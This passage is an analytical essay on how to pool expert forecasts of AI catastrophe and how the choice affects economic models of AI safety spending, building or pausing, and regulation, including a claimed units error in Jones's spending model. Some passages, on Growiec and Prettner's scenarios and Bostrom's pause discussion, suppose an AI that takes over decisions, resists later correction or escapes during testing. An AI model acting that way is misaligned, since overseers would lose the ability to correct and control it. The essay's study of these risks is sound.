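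Jones knows that his baseline values are guesses, so he also ran 10 million simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table of terms, and calculated the best budget for each. These budgets averaged 8.1% of GDP. The best budget was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When he let the baseline risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. With the original range and one future generation, the average was 18.4%.

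Jones mainly uses these averages to show how often the case for spending survives a change of assumptions. The simulation gives each draw its own budget and then averages the budgets, so 8.1% is what a planner would spend on average if research could settle every question before the money was spent. It isn't the budget for a planner who is unsure of the values, because that planner has to choose one budget before knowing which draw is true.

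The baseline risk enters the objective as a multiplier, so on the mixture reading the planner should take the arithmetic mean of the risk estimates and solve the model once. Ord's advice to calculate under each estimate before averaging leads to the same budget, provided the planner averages each budget's outcomes across the estimates and then picks the budget with the best average.

The running example shows how far the two procedures can diverge:

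| Forecast | Best budget if this forecaster is right |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 5% | 32.6% |
| 20% | 46.2% |
| Average of the five budgets | 18.9% |
| Best single budget, at the mean risk of 5.2% | 33.1% |

The average budget equals the model's recommended budget at a risk of 1.3%, about a quarter of the forecasts' arithmetic mean. Budgets rise with the logarithm of the risk, so averaging them limits the influence of high forecasts much as pooling in log-odds does. In the model, a planner who spends 18.9% instead of 33.1% loses about 0.28 years of consumption, or $15,500 a person, averaged over the five forecasts.

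The removable share and the value of life are also multipliers, so a planner can replace them with their means if they are independent of each other and of the risk. Effectiveness and the number of years are not multipliers, so the planner has to average over them inside the objective. Doing this with Jones's ranges gives a single best budget of about 10.6% of GDP, compared with his 8.1%. With a risk of up to 10%, the best budget is about 27%, compared with his 20.7%. If the rest of the model is sound, uncertainty about the risk is therefore a weaker reason to limit spending than the simulations suggest.

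### A mismatch in the units

The recommended spending in the baseline result, though, costs the representative person about four times what the benefit is worth. Spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of ten years, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total, and it reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With a life valued at 122 years of consumption, as in the model, that reduction of a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.4 years of consumption.

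A simple dollar calculation shows the same problem without solving the model. In his August 2025 slides, Jones states that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, while a year's GDP is about $86,000 a person. The first dollars reduce risk more than the last ones, but at baseline even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents of benefit.

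The likely source of the discrepancy is the length of the period. When Jones calculates how much the spending reduces the risk, he counts ten years of spending. A footnote explains that a year's GDP is only one tenth of the spending the model measures, because the period lasts ten years. But when he weighs the cost against the value of life, he expresses that value in years of consumption, as though the period lasted one year. If the cost covers ten years, the remaining life should be worth about 12 periods of consumption instead of 122.

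The 15.8% could instead be a share of one year's income, paid once, as in Lashkari's slides, which use 16% of $86,000. The cost would then be only 0.16 years of income, but a single payment of that size would remove about a tenth of the removable risk, or 0.05 percentage points, which is worth 0.06 years of income. The spending would still return about 40 cents on the dollar.

This point rests on arithmetic with Jones's own numbers, not on a published correction, since neither Lashkari nor the other discussant whose comments are public raises it. Jones's January 2025 draft has the same footnote and the same 15.8%. The abstract of the published chapter, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

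If a factor of ten is missing, the 423 in the equation becomes 42.3, and the cut-off rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%. The budgets change as follows.

| Baseline risk | As published | With the ten years counted | Ten years counted, one future generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, 5.2% | 33% | 9% | 23% |
| Jones's baseline (also the median), 1% | 15.8% | 0% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, 0.66% | 11% | 0% | 0.3% |
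| With the one-in-a-billion forecast, 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction makes the choice of pooling rule matter far more. In the published version, the optimal programme is huge under both rules, so a planner can start spending before the choice is settled. In the corrected version, a planner who counts only present lives spends 9% of GDP under the arithmetic mean and nothing under the geometric mean of odds. Jones's baseline probability of 1% also falls below the cut-off for any spending. A planner who averages over all of Jones's original ranges would spend nothing either, because the first dollar would return about 52 cents. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2026) quotes Jones as saying that even a 1% probability would justify economically large action. Under the corrected calculation, that is true only if safety spending works better than his baseline assumes, or if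 future people count.

Jones's lower bound of 1.8% has the same problem. Lashkari rewrites that calculation in dollars, as the elasticity times $100,000, so an elasticity of 0.01 gives $1,000 a person. That is about 1.8% of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year over the ten years the spending is supposed to last.

### How effective the first dollars are

The corrected cut-off depends on a figure for the effectiveness of safety spending that Jones had to assume. He lists the evidence on whether mitigation spending works among his open questions, and Lashkari questioned the elasticity of 0.01. The effectiveness figure is also an odd basis for judging a small programme, because Jones's curve starts from what would happen if a country spent its entire output on safety for a year, which nobody proposes. The first laboratories and evaluation teams might remove far more risk per dollar than the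 curve implies, because they would work on the easiest problems.

In his August talk, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. That comes to about $294 for each of the 340 million people in the United States. At $10 million a life, the spending is justified if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points. The pooled probability determines what share of the risk that reduction represents.

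| Pooled probability | Part of the risk that $100 billion must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, 5.2% | 0.06% |
| Median, 1% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, 0.66% | 0.4% |
| With the one-in-a-billion forecast, 0.07% | 4.4% |

Jones's curve implies that $100 billion would remove about 0.12% of the risk, so the spending passes the cost-benefit test only in the top row. If it removed 1% of the risk, it would pass in the top three rows, and the planner could approve it without deciding how to pool the forecasts. A 1% reduction doesn't seem far-fetched, but no measurements support it, and a pooled probability of catastrophe doesn't measure how much spending reduces the risk.

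In her published comment on the chapter, *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier also questions the value Jones places on a life, though she finds the case for significant spending hard to dispute. She notes that Jones prices extinction as the sum of individual deaths, using figures that governments apply to road and air safety. To see what countries have paid to avoid extinction, she looks at asteroids. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion, on a generous count, to cut the chance of an asteroid destroying the country over ten years by about 0.0012 percentage points. For 340 million people, this implies about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone ten years from now.

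Putting Chevalier's figure into Jones's equation raises the published cut-off to 2.4%, the same effect as dividing by the missing factor of ten. With both changes, the cut-off would be about 24%, higher than any of the five forecasts. But her figure describes what governments have done, and she doesn't claim they were right. She suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority.

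Chevalier points out that much of the Covid-19 spending Jones uses as a comparison protected the people who bore its cost. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a death rate of around 0.3%, and those who stayed at home were safer for it. Safety work that prevents human extinction protects every country, whoever pays. If one country pays for the research, others have less reason to, and if it slows its own AI development, others may speed theirs up. Jones models a single representative person, so the calculation leaves out these reactions. A national planner has to multiply the pooled probability by the share of the risk that its own spending can remove, which may be much smaller than the half that Jones assumes.

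## How the pooled probability changes the verdict on building or pausing

Several models ask whether developers should build advanced AI at all, instead of how much to spend on making it safe. They compare a world without advanced AI to a gamble in which AI either makes people much richer or longer-lived, or kills everyone. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if developers build, and let extinction count as zero welfare. Building is then the better choice when:

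(1 − p) × welfare if AI succeeds > welfare without AI

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

p\* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare if AI succeeds)

A planner builds if the pooled probability is below p\* and stops if it is above. With the running example's five forecasts, the choice between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds changes the verdict only if p\* lies between 0.66% and 5.2%. On the mixture reading, the arithmetic mean is again the one to compare with p\*.

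### Faster growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it, but that launching AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The highest risk worth accepting depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. Above 1, welfare has an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

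Suppose the coefficient is 2. Jones values a year of life today at six times a year's consumption, so yearly welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. He discounts the future at 2% a year, half of it for the chance of dying. The discounted totals are:

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The break-even probability of catastrophe is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%, where 325 is the total without AI and 341.7 is the total with it. Faster growth can only reduce the small amount subtracted from 350, and most of that 350 is available without AI. Even infinite consumption from the first day would raise the total only to 350 and the break-even to 7.1%.

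Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halves the death rate, the discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, the total with AI rises to 458, and the break-even becomes 29%. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units because both change a person's chance of being alive.

| Risk aversion | AI speeds up growth | AI gives infinite consumption at once | AI speeds up growth and halves mortality |
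|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In his August 2025 slides, Jones summarises the findings as 33% for logarithmic utility, 2% or less for a coefficient of 2 or 3, and 25% if AI halves mortality. The "2% or less" fits a coefficient of 3 but not 2. The 33% is the accumulated risk when the planner stops AI, not a break-even, and it comes from a simpler version of the model in which AI adds a risk of extinction every year it runs. The planner keeps AI running until the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, that ratio is 10. Under logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and by then the accumulated risk is 33%. If the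 annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, already below 6, so the planner never starts, but someone who read the 33% as a limit on acceptable risk would approve the technology.

### A stricter break-even and where it comes from

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower figures. They expect AI to bring explosive growth only if it takes over the main economic and political decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. In their baseline, growth is 1.75% a year without a takeover and 30% with one, the discount rate is 3%, and risk aversion is 1.5. If misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately, the break-even is 0.28%. (One passage of the April 2026 version prints 0.0028%, but the paper's table and its discussion of results both support 0.28%.)

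They also consider an AI that starts with the right goals but resists later correction, and so causes extinction 50 years after taking over. The break-even risk in this case is 1.2%, on top of a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction. It is higher because, at a 3% discount rate, welfare after year 50 makes up only about 22% of the total at stake. If the danger instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption for as long as AI is in charge, their baseline planner never builds the AI.

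The 0.28% becomes 45% at a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 and about 0.001% at a coefficient of 2, a far wider swing than in Jones's model. The reason seems to be the model's high implicit value of life. The paper's tables can be reproduced only if consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as it would be if consumption were measured in dollars and subsistence were one dollar a year. At a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones uses 6 years of consumption, and in his spending model he values a 40-year-old's whole remaining life at about 180.

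Replacing the 430 with Jones's 6 and changing nothing else raises the break-even from 0.28% to about 16%. The 16% follows from Growiec and Prettner's published tables, though they don't report it. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the sum of the deaths it involves may still prefer the lower break-even, but it doesn't follow from the values that governments use for individual lives. A planner who uses those values would build under either pooling rule.

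Their paper also shows why the planner needs probabilities that are conditional on building. They split the probability of doom into four steps: transformative AI arrives, it takes over, it is misaligned from the start, or it is aligned at first but can't be corrected. Someone could reach the superforecasters' 0.38% by giving the first step a 20% chance and each of the others 10%. The chance of doom given a takeover is then 19%. These numbers are the economists' illustration, and the superforecasters may have reasoned differently. Still, someone who thinks doom is unlikely because nobody will build such an AI has given no reason to build it. With a break-even of 1.9%, a planner would approve the project using the 0.38% but reject it using the 19%. For the rest of this section, the five forecasts in the running example are probabilities of catastrophe given that developers build.

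### Extra years of life for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive and measures their remaining years. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building then raises life expectancy when:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

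This holds for any p below 97%. The 97% depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even would be 33%. Discounting future years at 3%, a rate Bostrom uses in his later models, lowers the 97% to about 44%. All three break-evens are well above both pooled probabilities in the running example.

Critics have objected that the model treats very different events as equal. In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. This makes a 97% chance that everyone dies equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants. Jones makes a similar assumption and acknowledges that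 many people would reject it, which could lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

Counting future people lowers the break-even probability. Let F be the number of future life-years the planner counts for each person now alive, all of which extinction would prevent. If those future lives would be just as long without AI, the break-even is 1,360/(1,400 + F). It falls to 5.2% when F is about 25,000, or roughly 340 generations the size of today's, and to 0.66% when F is about 200,000, or roughly 2,800 generations. The choice of pooling rule therefore decides the verdict for a planner who counts between about 340 and 2,800 future generations. A planner who counts more stops under both rules.

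However, giving the future more weight can raise the break-even probability of catastrophe if future people also benefit from longer lives. Jones lowers the discount rate in a case where AI brings infinite consumption and risk aversion is 2. Without any fall in mortality, the break-even drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, it rises from 30% to 91%, partly because the lower death rate makes the population grow permanently faster.

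### The two pools against the break-evens

| Model and case | Break-even | Geometric mean of odds, 0.66% | Arithmetic mean, 5.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, immediate extinction | 0.28% | Stop | Stop |
| Growiec and Prettner, extinction after 50 years | 1.2% | Build | Stop |
| Jones, risk aversion 3 | 1.9% | Build | Stop |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | 4.9% | Build | Stop |
| Jones, risk aversion 3, AI halves mortality | 26.5% | Build | Build |
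| Jones, nearly logarithmic utility | 35% | Build | Build |
| Bostrom, present people only | 97% | Build | Build |

In the three rows where the two pools lead to different verdicts, AI's only benefit is faster growth, and welfare has a ceiling. If AI is also expected to lengthen lives substantially, the break-even probability rises above both pools. For a planner who accepts one of these models, whether AI would lengthen lives that much matters more than how to average the forecasts.

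The second row also depends on timing. If more than about a quarter of the 0.66% is a risk of immediate extinction, the planner who pools in log-odds stops as well.

A wrong decision loses more welfare the further the true probability of catastrophe is from the break-even. At a break-even of 4.9%, a planner who builds when the true probability is 5.2% loses about 0.3% of the welfare that successful AI would bring, while one who stops when it is 0.66% loses about 4.2%. A planner who uses 2.9%, the average of the two pooled probabilities, would build at a break-even of 4.9% but stop at 1.9%.

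### The value of waiting

The break-even models only let the planner build now or never. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's model to include pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code behind the pause results, and in the corrected version a pause is optimal in some cases.

A pause can also be valuable without making AI any safer, because we may learn during it which forecaster is right. Suppose a catastrophe costs L and building brings benefits worth 0.02L, so building breaks even at a 2% risk of catastrophe. Two equally credible forecasters put the risk at 10% and 0.1%.

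| Choice | If 10% is right | If 0.1% is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −0.08L | +0.019L | −0.0305L |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn who is right, then decide | 0 | +0.019L | +0.0095L |

Never building is better than building now, but learning first is better than either. The planner should pay at most 0.0095L for an answer that is certain and immediate, or $95,000 a person if L is $10 million. If the answer takes ten years and the planner discounts at 3% a year, it is worth about 0.007L.

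This value disappears if the planner replaces the two estimates with one fixed number, because a pause then can't reveal anything that would change the decision. With the arithmetic mean, 5.05%, building has an expected loss of 0.0305L whether it happens now or later, so a pause is worth no more than a permanent ban. With the geometric mean of odds, about 1%, building now appears to have an expected gain of a little under 0.01L, and a pause seems only to postpone the benefits. The arithmetic mean is enough for choosing between building now and never building, but a planner who can wait also needs the individual estimates.

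The value of learning which of the running example's five forecasters is right also depends on the break-even. The next table shows this value as a share of the welfare that successful AI would bring.

| Break-even | Forecasts below the break-even | Value of learning who is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28% | 2 of 5 | 0.09% |
| 1.9% | 3 of 5 | 0.9% |
| 4.9% | 3 of 5 | 2.7% |
| 26.5% or more | 5 of 5 | 0 |

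If the break-even probability is 0.28%, stopping is the better choice under either pooled probability, but learning which forecasters are right still has some value because two of them may be right that building is safe enough. If the break-even is 26.5%, learning this has no value, since the planner would build whichever forecaster was right. Learning is most valuable when the break-even equals the arithmetic mean, so a planner whose pooled probability is close to the break-even has the most to gain from a pause that produces evidence.

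### What a pause would have to reveal

If one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.1%, the planner switches to building only if the evidence lowers the weight on the first expert from 50% to below about 19%. The evidence must be at least 4.2 times as likely if the second expert is right as if the first is.

Suppose the pause produces one safety evaluation, which an AI system would pass 90% of the time if the optimist is right and 30% of the time if the pessimist is right. A pass leaves a 25% weight on the pessimist and a pooled risk of 2.6%. The planner would refuse to build with or without that result, so the evaluation is worth nothing. If the system would instead pass only 10% of the time when the pessimist is right, a pass lowers the pooled risk to 1.1% and the planner builds. This evaluation is worth about 0.0046L, roughly half the value of learning for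 certain who is right.

The planner can only make these calculations if the forecasters say in advance what they expect the tests to show. If the pessimist thinks a dangerous system is as likely as a safe one to pass every test, no number of passes should reduce the weight on the pessimist's forecast. Before a pause begins, a government could ask each expert which results would change their mind, then fund the tests whose results the experts disagree about most.

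Bostrom models a much weaker test, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 0.1% risk passes 99.9% of the time, so each pass shifts the odds toward the optimist by a factor of only 1.11. The planner would need 14 passes in a row to reach 4.2. But in his model a new test comes only after safety work has cut the remaining risk by a fifth, and eight such cuts would bring 10% down to 1.7%, below the break-even. The pause would then have been worthwhile because it made the system safer, before the tests had settled who was right about the initial risk. Bostrom finds that testing always raises expected welfare, but by small percentages, which he attributes partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive.

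In his models of timing, the pooling rule can change the decision to pause even when it doesn't change the decision to build. In the simplest one, about 2.5% of people die each year while they wait for AI, so waiting makes sense only if safety work reduces the risk quickly enough to compensate. A planner who starts from a 5.2% probability of catastrophe should wait if the work removes more than about 36% of the remaining risk each year, while one who starts from 0.66% should wait only if it removes more than about 97%. If the work removes half the remaining risk each year, the first planner waits between seven and eight months and the second launches immediately.

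The first planner would eventually launch, because the recommended delay depends on the current level of risk, which falls during the wait. People alive next year will also have about 40 years left on average, but a planner who repeats the calculation later gets a shorter delay.

Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful after developers have a system capable of general intelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. He recommends reaching that point quickly and being ready to slow down there. The models behind this advice assume the risk of catastrophe comes at launch, so in them developers can build and study the system without causing a catastrophe. A planner who thinks the system could escape during testing has a reason to pause earlier, even though researchers would learn less.

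Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less scrupulous builders, or a temporary pause might become permanent. In the case of the two experts, suppose there is some chance that another country builds during the pause at twice the risk, with the same benefits for everyone. If that happens, the average result is −0.081L. The pause is still better than building now as long as that chance is below about 44%. This assumes that the pause otherwise reveals which expert is right and the government then acts on the answer. A government gains nothing from learning the answer if it would keep the ban after good news or lift it after bad news.

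## Regulation and the reduction in risk that a policy buys

A safety rule or a research programme is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by enough. With p for the probability and L for the loss per person:

benefit per person = (p without the policy − p with the policy) × L

The surveys that supply most published estimates ask only for the level of risk. Two experts who both say 5% may disagree about how much a proposed rule would help, with one expecting it to lower the risk to 4.9% and the other to 1%. Jones filled this gap by assuming that spending could remove half of the risk. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) values a reduction in all man-made threats to humanity over the next hundred years. It also starts from a cut of one half, following an earlier paper on asteroids, and then tries other fractions. Such calculations estimate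 what a cut in risk would be worth if someone could achieve it.

### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending to prevent catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider spending by the United States government. Their programme runs for ten years and covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

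| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biological defences | $176.4 billion |
| Monitoring of wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| Research on AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

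The total is $319.6 billion, and they allow for up to $400 billion. They then assume that the programme lowers the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe kills at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
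3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this comes to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

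The conclusion depends on the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which they support with a thought experiment instead of evidence. They ask the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That seems a modest claim for vaccines and pathogen monitoring. It is harder to assess for AI, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of research removes.

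Their probability for AI comes from Ord, who puts the existential risk at 10% over the next century, based on a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of disaster if it arrives. Combined with his 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, the total is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. The four steps use none of these numbers. The benefit would still be $646 billion if the total were 1% or 10% a decade, and the level of risk only affects how believable the reduction is. Removing 0.1 percentage points from 1.85% means preventing about one catastrophe in eighteen, whereas removing it from 0.15% would mean preventing two in three.

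Shulman and Thornley also count all of Ord's 10% as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths, but his estimate is for a slightly different event. It is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control that leaves most people alive.

They don't say how much of the 0.1-point reduction comes from the AI research, and their programme might pass a cost-benefit test without it, since they argue in a footnote that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing pandemics no worse than COVID-19. The AI research therefore needs to be assessed separately. On their cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on it breaks even if it lowers the ten-year risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. If the running example's forecasts covered the same decade, that would be 0.03% of the arithmetic mean and 0.23% of the geometric mean of odds. Both look achievable,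 so for a budget this small the choice of pooling rule matters little unless the research does almost nothing to reduce the risk.

### The same method with the tournament's forecasts

The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses Shulman and Thornley's method but holds the relative reduction in risk constant instead of the absolute reduction. It estimates the value of removing 1% of the initial risk, which would lower a probability of 0.73% to about 0.72%. The benefit is therefore proportional to the forecast.

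The post calculates expected American deaths from an AI catastrophe by 2050 by multiplying the superforecasters' 0.73% probability by a tenth of the projected United States population, the smallest death toll that counts as a catastrophe in the tournament. The result is roughly 0.3 million deaths. Avoiding 1% of them, at $7 million a life and a 3% discount rate, is worth $8.4 billion, or about $300 million a year over the 28 years. For comparison, the post cites Ord's estimate that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

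The post gives dollar values only for the superforecasters. The domain experts' values below come from scaling those figures up by the ratio of the two groups' forecasts.

| Event | Value of removing 1% of the risk, superforecasters | The same, domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | $8.4 billion | $58 billion |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | $3.4 billion | $125 billion |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | $10.5 billion | $83 billion |

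The domain experts' $58 billion for preventing a catastrophe is too low. It is less than their figure for preventing extinction, which can't be right because extinction is one kind of catastrophe. The method counts only a tenth of the population as dying in a catastrophe, but the domain experts think more than a fifth of catastrophes by 2050 would kill nearly everyone. Counting those at their full death toll raises the domain experts' figure to about $170 billion and the superforecasters' to about $11 billion, and the gap between the groups grows from sevenfold to about fifteenfold.

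A programme that removes 1% of the risk by 2050 for $50 billion would fail a cost-benefit test on the superforecasters' risk estimates and pass on the domain experts'. This assumes that the programme would remove 1% whichever group is right, but the two groups may disagree as much about the programme's effect as they do about the risk.

### When risk and tractability go together

Suppose expert A puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks a proposed programme could remove 1% of that risk. Expert B puts it at 0.1% and thinks the programme could remove 80%. A therefore expects the probability to fall by 0.2 percentage points, to 19.8%, and B expects it to fall by 0.08 points, to 0.02%.

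A planner who averages the two risks and the two removable shares gets 10.05% and 40.5%. Multiplying these averages gives a risk reduction of 4.07 percentage points, about twenty times what A expects and fifty times what B expects. The product is so large because it combines A's estimate of the risk with B's estimate of the share that can be removed. On the mixture reading, the right figure is 0.14 points, the average of A's 0.2 and B's 0.08.

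| Method | Fall in probability | Benefit per person at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk times average removable share | 4.07 points | $407,000 |
| Geometric mean of odds, before minus after | 0.86 points | $86,000 |
| Arithmetic mean, before minus after | 0.14 points | $14,000 |

If the programme cost $50,000 a person, both experts would reject it, since A values it at $20,000 and B at $8,000, but the planner in the first row would approve it.

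So would the planner in the second row, who pools the experts' probabilities in log-odds twice, once without the programme (1.56%) and once with it (0.70%). The fall is larger than either expert expects, and almost all of it comes from B, whose estimate drops fivefold. That is a large change in log-odds but a very small reduction in expected deaths. A defender of log-odds pooling could say that 1.56% and 0.70% are the best estimates of the risk in the two cases, but the planner must then accept that a programme can do more good than either expert expects.

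Arithmetic means avoid this problem if the planner averages the right quantity. The average risk is 10.05% without the programme and 9.91% with it, and the difference is again 0.14 points. A planner who wants to keep the average risk of 10.05% and multiply it by a single removable share has to weight each expert's share by that expert's risk:

removable share = (20% × 1% + 0.1% × 80%) / (20% + 0.1%) = 1.4%

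A's opinion of the programme counts 200 times as much as B's here, because if B is right there is little risk to remove. A planner with a limited budget for consulting experts will get the most useful advice about a remedy from those who think the danger is large.

Multiplying the separate averages can also understate the reduction in risk. If A thought the programme could remove 80% of the risk and B thought 1%, that method would still give 4.07 percentage points, but multiplying each expert's risk by their own estimate of the share removed, then averaging, would give 8.0. The log-odds method would give 0.92 points, about a ninth of the 8.0.

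A high forecast of AI catastrophe may reflect a technical problem that no grant would solve, or careless developers whom a rule could restrain. A low forecast may come from confidence that developers will fix most problems anyway. A forecaster with that confidence might call the danger very tractable and still expect a government programme to add nothing, because developers would do the work without it.

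### What official guidance requires

United States agencies analyse major rules under the 2003 edition of the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. The Biden administration replaced that edition in November 2023, but the office reinstated it in February 2025 under an executive order (Federal Register, 2025), as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

Under the 2003 text, agencies should generally use expected values and assume that society is risk neutral. An agency that wants to pay extra because experts disagree has to explain why. For rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, agencies must analyse the uncertainty formally, with probability distributions where they can. If scientific disagreement is too deep for a defensible distribution, they should describe the benefits and costs under several plausible scenarios. When they can't put a number on an important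 benefit, they should do a break-even calculation, which the circular calls a threshold analysis.

These instructions leave open how to pool experts' probabilities. The expected-value rule is consistent with the arithmetic mean if the experts hold rival views. The instruction on scenarios is close to Ord's advice to calculate under each estimate. An agency that followed the scenario instruction for experts A and B would report benefits of $20,000 and $8,000 a person, so a programme costing $50,000 a person would cost more than its benefits in both scenarios. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the 2003 guidance vague about catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can quantify with confidence.

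The circular's discount rates can matter as much as the forecasts. Shulman and Thornley note that agencies must use both 3% and 7%. At 7%, the forum post's $8.4 billion for an AI catastrophe by 2050 falls to about $2.9 billion, because a life saved 28 years from now counts for much less.

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's appraisal manual, is mandatory for departments that propose significant public spending and also governs impact assessments of regulations. Analysts must compare each option with business as usual, which for AI means estimating what developers would do without the rule. They must include the costs of risks that materialise and adjust for optimism bias, the proven tendency to be too hopeful about a proposal, by lowering the estimated benefits and raising the estimated costs. For a safety programme, that means lowering its advocates' estimate of how much it reduces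 risk.

The UK government also requires sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result changes with the main assumptions, and switching values, which are the break-even points for key assumptions. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the switching value for the fall in risk is 0.062 percentage points, since the $400 billion cost is 62% of the $646 billion benefit. Officials should not choose an option on its benefit-cost ratio alone, so even if a programme reduced risk by more than that, they would still have to consider who gains, what it costs the public sector and which effects have no price.

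The Green Book counts only a country's own residents, as does Shulman and Thornley's main calculation. With 69 million people instead of 330 million, Britain would gain about $135 billion from the same 0.1-point cut, far less than the programme's cost. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that a $1 trillion measure would be too expensive for the United States on their cautious assumptions but worthwhile for a coalition that split the bill. Valuing every life in the world at the American figure raises the forum post's $8.4 billion to $217 billion, a 26-fold increase that is larger than the gap between the two pooled probabilities in the running example.

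No government seems to have published an analysis of an AI rule that puts a price on catastrophic risk, and current American policy makes such an analysis unlikely soon. The executive order that restored the old circular also requires an agency to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one. For the 2025 fiscal year, it required the total cost of new and repealed rules to be well below zero. That limit counts costs and not benefits, so a rule that greatly reduced the risk of extinction would count only as a cost. The order exempts national security regulations, and this exemption might cover some AI rules.

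Agencies have also become less willing to price uncertain benefits. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule on gas turbines in which the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the illnesses and deaths that cleaner air prevents, because it thought the figures conveyed too much certainty. An agency that applies this standard to air pollution, which scientists have studied for decades, would be unlikely to accept a dollar value for AI catastrophe.

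A threshold analysis would still be possible under the 2003 circular. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a hypothetical AI rule that costs the American economy $5 billion a year for ten years breaks even if it lowers the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.008 percentage points. Expert A would have to believe that the rule removes 0.04% of the risk, and expert B that it removes 8%. The agency could ask each expert whether the rule would remove at least that share, and if both said yes, it could approve the rule without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.
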